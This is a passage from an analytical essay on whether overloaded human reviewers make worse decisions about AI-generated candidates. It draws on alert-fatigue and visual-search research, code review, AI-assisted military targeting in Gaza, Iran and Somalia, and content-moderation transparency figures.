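Two of the results don't fit the usual account of doctors worn out by their workload. Clinicians with more patients or more visits a year accepted reminders about as often as the others, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily. Neither result is conclusive, because annual totals don't show how rushed a particular visit was, and six reminders are few. Other research is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relationship between the volume of alerts and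 the share that clinicians overrode, but also a study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospital nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than those who received fewer than 10, though the study relied partly on the nurses' own reports. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of wearable patient monitors, found that 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects and 14 reported positive ones.

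The findings on patents and alerts may both be explained by people choosing whatever takes the least work when they are short of time. An examiner can grant a patent with almost no explanation but must argue for a rejection. A doctor can close a reminder with a click, but accepting it may mean ordering a test. If so, which errors become more common under overload would depend on how an organisation sets up the task. Overload should produce more wrongful actions if the system acts unless a reviewer writes an objection, and more missed cases if the system does nothing until a reviewer writes a justification.

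### When errors are rare

Reviewers can also miss errors because errors are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when 1% did. Researchers have since found this rare-target effect with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and American airport screeners show it too.

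HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workflow of a hospital's screening service over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. People can miss an even larger share of very rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

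Habit may be part of the explanation. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* says that, in some circumstances, people get used to answering "nothing there" and answer too quickly. But giving them more time doesn't seem to be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms.

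A reviewer who checks AI candidates is looking for false positives. Loosening the threshold makes these more common, so this effect gives no reason to expect reviewers to overlook a larger share of them. The effect is a problem for accurate systems, where false positives are rare. At the 2005 miss rates, if half of 10,000 candidates were false positives, reviewers would miss 7% of them, or 350. If only 1% were, reviewers would miss 30% of them, or 30. The accurate system would still lead to far fewer wrongful actions, but a test in which half the cases were false would have predicted only 7. Naito expects the same pattern in AI review, with people checking less when errors are rare and missing a disproportionate share of them.

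### AI advice against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) studies how people use AI advice under time pressure. Participants used sets of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Some saw an AI recommendation and explanation before deciding, some saw them only after making a first decision, some had no help, and some had a mixture.

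In the larger experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, some with a timer to hurry them. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first were quicker and over-relied on the AI more often than people in the other groups. Without the timer, this difference did not appear. Swaroop and colleagues think the recommendation works as an anchor, a starting point that people adjust away from if they have time.

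An earlier experiment with 159 people, in which the timer was switched on and off between five-minute blocks, had mixed results. People changed how they worked when they first faced time pressure, but kept working in much the same way after the timer was removed. If that also happens at work, a team might keep its hurried habits after a busy period, though a few minutes of puzzles is weak evidence for that.

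People also differed a lot in how much they relied on the AI, and those who relied on it too much in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. In an exploratory analysis, the people who relied on it less did better with the AI's help than either they or the AI would have done alone. Swaroop and colleagues also cite earlier work in which time pressure sometimes increased reliance on AI and sometimes reduced it, depending on the task and when the pressure came.

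Even without a time limit, people leave many AI errors uncorrected. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, chose questions on which the AI was right 60% of the time. They gave ten visual puzzles each to 100 people, 20 of whom had no AI help. Another 80 people each got ten logic questions from the US law-school admission test. What the AI showed alongside its answer varied by group. Groups corrected between 16% and 38% of the AI's errors on the visual puzzles, and between 28% and 48% on the logic questions.

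The visual puzzles were hard. People without AI solved only 25% of them, while those with it solved 54% to 61%. Cohen and colleagues counted an error as corrected only if the person found the right answer, so someone who rejected the AI's answer and picked another wrong one counted as a failure. Some of the uncorrected errors therefore reflect the limits of the reviewer's ability rather than blind trust, and extra time would help only if the reviewer could solve the problem.

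### Twice as many code changes and no more reversals

The best counterexample to the idea that overloaded review must lead to worse decisions is a software company that told its engineers to double their output. In a study of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes there from January 2024 to April 2026, He and colleagues found that the share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise.

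Much as the capacity models predict, each reviewer did about as much careful work as before, and the additional proposals were approved without comment or reviewed automatically. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number that reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of proposals with a human comment fell, but because there were so many more proposals, the number with a comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did.

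Human review became rarer for all kinds of code changes, and AI-written ones did not get less attention than others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

The number of reversals doesn't fully show whether this did harm, because it leaves out faults that nobody notices and faults that developers fix in a later change instead of undoing the original. AI could even make reversals rarer without making the code better, because a developer who can get a repair written in minutes has less reason to undo the original change.

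The figures on bug fixes don't rule this out. Each developer's bug fixes grew 2.6-fold as AI use increased, compared with 2.1-fold for new features and 1.8-fold for all changes. He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the added fixes repaired old faults or new ones. When they tested whether bug fixes followed AI-written changes, they looked only at the same developer's work over the next 7 or 14 days, so they missed any repairs by colleagues and any faults that took months to show up.

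He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, reversals would probably have risen when they reviewed a smaller share of changes. Either they had not been catching many such faults, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. The study can't show which. It also can't settle whether there are longer-term harms, on which earlier research disagrees. He and colleagues cite work that found AI-generated code adding technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder, and a controlled experiment that found AI-assisted code no harder for other developers to maintain.

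The fall in human review isn't as clear everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, roughly the same rate as before coding agents came into use. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a small number of prolific contributors may account for it. The rate dropped below 30% for contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", whose activity suggests heavy automation.

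### Physicians who improved on poor advice

Reviewers can also do much better than the system they are checking. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 American critical-care physicians on written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had already rated every option. In an analysis of 6,928 past patients, the AI's recommendations had looked better overall than the decisions their doctors had made, but the experiment used complex cases, where the AI's advice was often poor.

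Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the top-rated options 56% of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so only 32% of the time. Physicians without AI did so 47% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference from 56%. So the physicians could overcome poor advice, but the experiment does not show that they did better with it than without it.

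Physicians who saw the AI's plan chose exactly that plan 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who had not seen it. They moved towards it about as much when the advice was poor as when it was good, which looks like overreliance. But when the advice was poor, many chose a neighbouring option, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the drugs, and these adapted plans were often good. A few commented that the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

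Showing physicians more suggestions did not help them choose a top-rated treatment. They chose one 48% of the time when they saw two or three options to consider, and 43% of the time when they saw a list of options to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the longer lists took attention away from the patient. The difference between showing one recommendation and showing several to consider was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that extra advice can interfere with a reviewer's own thinking.

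These physicians had advantages that an overloaded reviewer may lack. They were experts with four to six cases each, and they could change a plan as well as accept or reject it. They decided quickly, with a median of 106 seconds per decision, but nobody was counting how many patients they got through. The experiment did not vary the workload, so it can't show how much of their good judgement they would keep under a heavier one.

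### How far the findings apply to AI candidates

The rare-target effect is the best established of these findings for people in general, with support from twenty years of experiments and some evidence from professionals at work. The evidence on shorter review time comes from a single agency but covers more than a million real decisions. The mechanism doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the application, so the effect probably carries over to AI candidates wherever approving takes less work than rejecting.

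Experiments show that people who review AI output leave many errors uncorrected even when nobody hurries them. The code study also shows that human review can cover a much smaller share of proposals when AI multiplies their number. The evidence that time pressure makes people rely too much on AI advice comes from laboratory puzzles.

None of these studies varied the number of AI candidates per reviewer and then checked whether the decisions were right. The claim that overload leads to worse decisions about AI candidates is therefore still an inference, mainly from the patent study. The inference is strong where human reviewers are the only check and catch many errors, but weaker where automated checks can take over some of their work, as they may have done at the software company.

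## What happened when military targeting was measured by the number of targets?

In military targeting, a candidate is a person, vehicle or building that software or an analyst nominates for attack. Intelligence staff and lawyers review it, and a commander decides whether to strike. Armies have increased the number of candidates far more than any experiment on reviewers has. They often publish how many targets they nominated or hit, but very little about how many were the right ones. Most of what outsiders know about whether the targets were right comes from leaks and groups that count the dead.

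### What the headline figures count

The most quoted figures come from Aviv Kochavi, who had recently stepped down as head of the Israeli military. He said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI system had produced 100 in a single day. He was referring to the use of the Gospel, software that recommends buildings and other sites to bomb, in the eleven-day war of May 2021. Taken literally, his figures imply a 730-fold increase in the daily rate, though they compare an ordinary year with a day of war. Kochavi added that the army attacked about half of the new targets. Reviewers may have rejected many of the others as bad targets, or the air force may not have got to them.

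The American equivalent is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage and other intelligence. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The system puts data from many sensors on one map, marks possible targets, suggests weapons and passes each request up the chain of command. The army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through the Scarlet Dragon series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history.

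That is a hundredfold reduction in staff. Probasco, who describes how the army developed the system, does not say how many wrong targets either cell chose. An exercise should be a good place to find out, because the organisers set up the practice targets and know which are real. Army leaders now hope that units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. This is a better goal than a target count, since dismissing a target is also a decision. But if a cell of 20 people divided the work so that only one person looked at each target, that person would have 72 seconds to decide. Probasco gives no test for whether a decision is high-quality.

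CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. It says this was ten times what was possible before, but does not explain how it got the factor of ten. The number of strikes also depends on ships, aircraft, missiles and preparation. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* notes that officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years. According to Vision of Humanity, US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, put the total struck at more than 13,000 by 9 April, an average of about 300 a day after the first day. The first thousand probably came largely from a stock of prepared targets, and are a poor guide to how fast Maven can find new ones.

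### Gaza: 37,000 names and 20 seconds

In November 2023, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts in +972 Magazine from current and former intelligence officers. One source, who had worked in the army's targets division, compared it to a factory. The source said that staff worked too fast to look into a target in depth and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. This is unusually direct evidence that an organisation rewarded volume, although it comes from an anonymous source.

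Abraham's second report, in April 2024, described Lavender, a system that recommends people as targets, whereas the Gospel recommends buildings. According to six intelligence officers, Lavender scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and it listed as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Officers checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% were linked to these groups. The army then let its staff use the list without checking why the software had chosen each person. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

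At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks, compared with about 20 years at an hour each. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking the target's sex would catch a wrongly listed woman, but it would miss a man who had the same name as a fighter or had inherited a fighter's phone. Abraham's sources gave both as examples of the system's errors.

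The 10% error rate applies to one threshold, and one officer said the size of the list depended on where the army set the bar for counting somebody as a Hamas operative. A broader definition at times brought in police and civil defence workers. If the army checked its sample under a stricter definition, the real error rate under the looser one would have been higher. The figure also covers only whether the listed person had a link to an armed group. It leaves out relatives and neighbours who died beside a correctly identified man, and the officers said the army usually struck such men at home, at night.

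The Israeli military disputes most of this. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own rules. The two accounts differ most about review. Officers could spend 20 seconds on a target even if the rules require an independent examination, so the military's description of its rules doesn't refute the officers' description of their work. Figures on review times and rejections would help settle the matter, but the military has not released any.

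It is much harder to say whether decisions got worse. Israeli officials claimed that AI reduces targeting errors and improves estimates of civilian harm. Just Security contrasted that claim with the Palestinian death toll, which had passed 18,000 by December 2023. The toll is terrible, but on its own it can't show that AI made individual decisions worse, because the army also changed how many civilian deaths it would accept. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks it allowed 15 or 20 for a single junior militant. Under that rule, even a perfectly accurate target list would have led to thousands of civilian deaths.

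AI may have added to the harm in a different way, by making the target list long enough for the bombing to continue, whatever the precision of each entry. An army that finds 50 targets a year by hand would run out of them in the first days of a war. Officers told Abraham that this is roughly what happened, and that commanders then shouted at them for more. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* does not treat AI as the sole cause of the deaths, and quotes Abraham's view that AI let Israel get the results of carpet bombing while keeping the legitimacy of an attack based on data.

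### Minab: an old entry on a new list

The best-documented single error in an AI-assisted campaign happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Egypt Independent reports Iranian state media's figures of 168 children and 14 adults. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, though the head of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

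The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and at the time of the strike American databases still listed it as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. By 2017, walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. An analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but the analyst's software was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

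Officials then reportedly added hundreds of possible targets in the weeks before the war, greatly enlarging the database needing review, according to Newswav, citing the Washington Post. It is unclear whether the school was among them. Three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages warning that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that the targets went onto the strike list anyway. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the alerts appeared inside the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets, and CNN's sources said officers ignored them for "expediency".

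Bloomberg also reported, according to Erfan's summary, that Maven reduced the time staff took to build and vet lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had meanwhile cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official looked at the Minab site before the strike. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. This is an unusual form of automation bias, because they were relying on a check that the software didn't perform.

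American doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder says it remains unclear whether vetting took place. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

### People, software or procedure

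Early accounts of the Iran school strike mostly blamed people. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes officials who told the New York Times in March that the error was "human error in wartime" and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises a Semafor report in which former military officials and others familiar with the operation said much the same. Lawfare argues that the fault lay in the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, not in the use of AI within it.

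Later reporting gives the software a larger role. EconoTimes cites Bloomberg's finding that Maven recommended the school site as a target, and the Arms Control Association describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets independently. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The headline of Erfan's article claims much more than the article itself does. According to Bloomberg's sources, investigators named overreliance on AI as one contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts.

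These accounts can be reconciled. A person failed to update the database, the software used the old entry, and other people who might have noticed had little time and perhaps too much faith in the software. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it doesn't show how much that person could check.

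To judge the effect of volume, it matters more whether a slower review would have saved the school, and there is good reason to think it would have. The check requested in the warnings would have helped, and a recent satellite photograph showed a playground. But staff had reviewed the building several times before, presumably under less pressure, and had left the entry unchanged. The Decoder notes that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so the problem of old data predates the use of Maven to nominate targets on this scale. Old data was enough to put a school in the database, and the rush before the war made it less likely that anyone would remove it.

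The evidence from the Iran campaign on the three questions is uneven. Commanders wanted a very large first wave and published the total, but no source shows that anybody earned praise or promotion for adding targets. Review reportedly fell steeply. The school strike was plainly a wrong decision, but nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether wrong decisions became more common, because that would require the number of errors among the other targets and a comparable figure from an earlier war. If the school had been the only error among the first 1,000 targets, the error rate would have been 0.1%, which almost any other user of AI decision support would be glad to have, but the strike would still have been one of the worst American targeting errors in decades.

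### Assessing the damage afterwards

Armies use *battle damage assessment* mainly to judge whether a strike worked and whether to strike again. American doctrine divides it into three phases. Analysts first assess the physical damage, then whether the target can still function, and finally the effect on the enemy's wider system, such as its navy or air defences. A strike that flattens the intended building counts as a success in the first phase even if the building is a school. An army could therefore complete this assessment for every strike and still not know how many of its targets warranted attack.

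At Minab, the procedure helped expose the error. A week after the strike, with the first two phases of the damage assessment finished, evidence was emerging that the military had hit the school by accident, at least partly because of outdated intelligence, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The Associated Press (2026), citing an unnamed official, reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Learning from the error took much longer. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but as of early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third phase. An official told CNN that the delay came from a need to investigate further, because the failures went back years and might have involved several layers. In late October, eight months after the strike, the inquiry was still unpublished.

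Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have meanwhile made dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Planners have added more public information about civilian activity, and they must review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before anyone authorises a strike.

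Most of these changes add checks instead of candidate targets, so they address the right problem. But Maven still cannot correct an old entry in the official database, and the new alerts will take up the same people's attention. CNN's sources describe officers who saw warnings and went ahead. More warnings will help only if somebody has the time and authority to remove a target because of them.

### Somalia before and after Maven

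Judging whether AI made targeting better or worse on average requires comparing many strikes. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, has tried to do this for Somalia. Shabibi (2026) published the analysis in *Maven's dawn* in November 2026, and The Intercept ran a partner version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The analysis compares alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when the US military introduced Maven's image recognition at Baledogle airbase, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures. The third row and the last column of the table below are calculated from them.

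| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to more deaths per strike. Only those 19 could be evidence of worse decisions, and that evidence is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With groups this small, the difference between one in seven and one in five could easily be chance.

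The United States also loosened its rules for strikes at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that forces could now attack anyone they deemed a member of the armed group Al Shabab, even if the person posed no threat to the United States, and that fewer agencies had to vet an attack. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. If the looser rules stayed in force, they covered nine of the 24 months before Maven's arrival and all 24 months after it. They could explain the whole rise. A month-by-month comparison might separate the two causes, since the rules should have had an effect from the spring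 of 2017 and Maven only from December.

No analysis of this kind can identify the strikes in which AI played a part, because the US military does not disclose them and may not know which they were. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular airstrikes. Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which matters because the system's advocates claim that it did. There is no good evidence that Maven increased harm either. The Intercept version calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

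According to Manson's book, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, Maven's first generation of models was less than 30% accurate in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

Somalia also shows that speed can damage review even when there is no sign of AI. In 2018, an American strike near El Buur killed a 22-year-old woman and her 4-year-old daughter. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) describes the military's review, which found that analysts had felt pressure to get the strike out as fast as possible and had not agreed on how many people they were looking at. Nothing in that account suggests that Maven was involved, but a before-and-after comparison would still count these deaths in Airwars'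 second period, after Maven arrived.

In one case, Maven did find a target that people had missed. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, its software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that the strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The vehicle would be a success in a count of detections, but if Barakat's account is right, it was a false positive. Better spotting by people would not have prevented the mistake, because the commander knew about the vehicle and misjudged who was in it.

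For Somalia, the answer to the first question is a weak yes. Maven's aims included finding more targets and speeding up strikes, but the sources describe no reward for the number of targets. Review did shrink, mainly because political leaders loosened the rules. Harm per strike may have grown, but the data cannot show why.

### Does speed have to cost judgement?

CSIS thinks Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour or quality of judgement, because people still validate what the software labels. The best support for this view comes from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven. In a March 2026 interview, he recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

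Suppose an analyst used to spend 100 minutes on each target, 97 collecting data and 3 thinking about it. If software did all the collecting, the analyst could handle ten times as many targets and still think about each for 10 minutes, so judgement could improve. At about 33 times the old output, thinking time would fall back to 3 minutes. CSIS also cites an unnamed official from Manson's book who said that large language models add a fivefold increase in speed on top of the tenfold increase from computer vision. At fifty times the old output, the analyst would have 2 minutes to think about each target, less than before the software arrived.

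The estimate is rough, and it counts the time spent collecting data as wasted. Some of it surely was, as when analysts carried printouts between terminals. But a person who has to ask another office for a file may also learn that the file is out of date. The note that could have saved the Minab school was in a tool that nobody had connected to the target database, and putting existing sources on one screen does not supply a missing one.

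The outcome then depends on whether commanders give the time they save to the reviewers or use it to hit more targets sooner. According to Bloomberg, they did the latter in February 2026, after the Pentagon had dismissed most of the people whose job was to look for civilians. CSIS describes what the software makes possible but gives no error rates from before and after its introduction, so its claim about judgement is plausible but unproven. It would still be a mistake to reject the claim, because nothing about targeting rules out an arrangement like the safety net in German breast screening, with few alerts and enough time for each.

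Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven and later the Pentagon's AI centre, criticises commanders more than the software. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying profession, which had declined so much during two decades of counterterrorism that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill its jobs. This shortage matters because 20 people can replace 2,000 only if they have the skill to tell a barracks from a school.

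Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that developers have optimised AI targeting systems to select and nominate targets, not to limit harm to civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that others see AI as a way to reduce casualties. Both could be right, because software that can recognise a missile launcher can presumably learn to recognise a playground. After Minab, Palantir added functions that look for reasons to disqualify a target. An army that used them well would remove more sites from its list, which would lower its target count.

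## What do removal counts show about the quality of content moderation?

Social media companies publish far more about their decisions than armies do. In content moderation, a candidate is a post, comment, video or account that may break a platform's rules. Software finds most candidates and often removes a post without human review as soon as its score is high enough. A person may look at the case only if the user complains, and sometimes not even then.

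Platforms mostly report four measures. *Content actioned* is the number of items they remove, cover with a warning or otherwise act on. The *proactive rate* is the share of those items that the platform found before any user reported them. *Time to removal* is how long an item stayed up. *Prevalence* is the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules, which platforms estimate by labelling a sample.

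Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, warns readers not to treat removal counts as a sign of effectiveness. Meta's *Content actioned* (2024) gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts containing the same link. When Meta spots the link and deletes the posts, its count rises by 10 million, though its detection is no better. The count also depends on Meta's counting rules. Deleting a post with four photos counts as five items on Facebook and one on Instagram. Posts that Meta blocks before they appear don't count at all, so a platform that got better at blocking spam would report fewer removals.

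The proactive rate leaves out violations that nobody finds, because Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines it as a share of the content that the company acted on. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) gave a proactive rate of over 97% but acknowledged that the rate doesn't show what the company misses.

### How all four measures can improve while mistakes multiply

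Suppose a small platform has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break its rules. Each post gets two views an hour for 50 hours unless the platform removes it sooner. The platform then lowers the threshold for automatic removal and speeds up its software.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 700 | 2,000 |
| Removed after a user report | 200 | 200 |
| Proactive rate | 71% | 90% |
| Time to removal | 10 hours | 5 hours |
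| Prevalence | 0.52% | 0.38% |
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 600 | 700 |
| Harmless posts removed | 100 | 1,300 |
| Precision | 86% | 35% |

The platform could truthfully announce that it removes nearly three times as much in half the time and that users see less bad content, but it also wrongly removes 13 times as many posts as before.

Prevalence doesn't reveal these mistakes because a harmless post gets no more views once the platform deletes it, and its earlier views count as harmless. The 1,200 extra mistakes reduce the number of harmless views, but this only raises prevalence from 0.373% to 0.377%, which nobody would notice.

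Prevalence is still the best of the four measures for finding out what a platform misses, because it gives more weight to violations that many people see. But it is expensive to estimate. If one view in a thousand is of violating content, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain only about ten such views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model instead of people to label the sample. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it would also use AI for this measurement. If similar models remove posts and label the sample, both may miss the same violations.

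To estimate wrongful removals, a platform has to re-check a sample of what it removed. Meta publishes such an estimate, and *Precision* (Meta, 2025) explains that two people may label each item, with a third settling any disagreement.

### What European platforms report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain each moderation decision in a *statement of reasons* and send it to the European Commission's public DSA Transparency Database. At the start of September 2026, the database listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

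That percentage is unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the reports that eight large platforms published for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but did not mark a single statement in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual but recorded practically all of them as made on the day the post appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on user content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contained only 170,000.

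According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. The automated share was 99% for spam but only 11% for violence and incitement, where context matters more.

Comparing one platform's removal counts over time can also mislead. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, and Social Media Today put the figure for the second half at about 112 million. Global Dating Insights notes that the later figure included comments for the first time, so the increase does not show that users broke the rules four times as often.

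Platforms must now report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems too. Accuracy here means the share of all tested items that the software classified correctly. The three figures are connected. If *b* is the share of tested items that break the rules, *P* is precision and *R* is recall, then

accuracy = 1 − *b* × [(1 − *R*) + *R* × (1 − *P*)/*P*].

The terms in the square brackets are the numbers of missed violations and false positives per violation. If all three figures describe the same items, solving for *b* shows what kind of material a platform must have tested. The last column below gives the result of this formula for the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

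| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145%, which is impossible |

YouTube's software could be 99% accurate while finding only 15 of every 10,000 violations, because almost everything it looked at was harmless. TikTok's figures, including recall hundreds of times higher than YouTube's, make sense only if nearly all the items it tested broke the rules. That can't be true of everything people upload, so its recall figure is little help in estimating what TikTok misses. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items, though they might be averages over several countries. These figures therefore can't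 be used to rank the platforms.

### Why reversals are not an error rate

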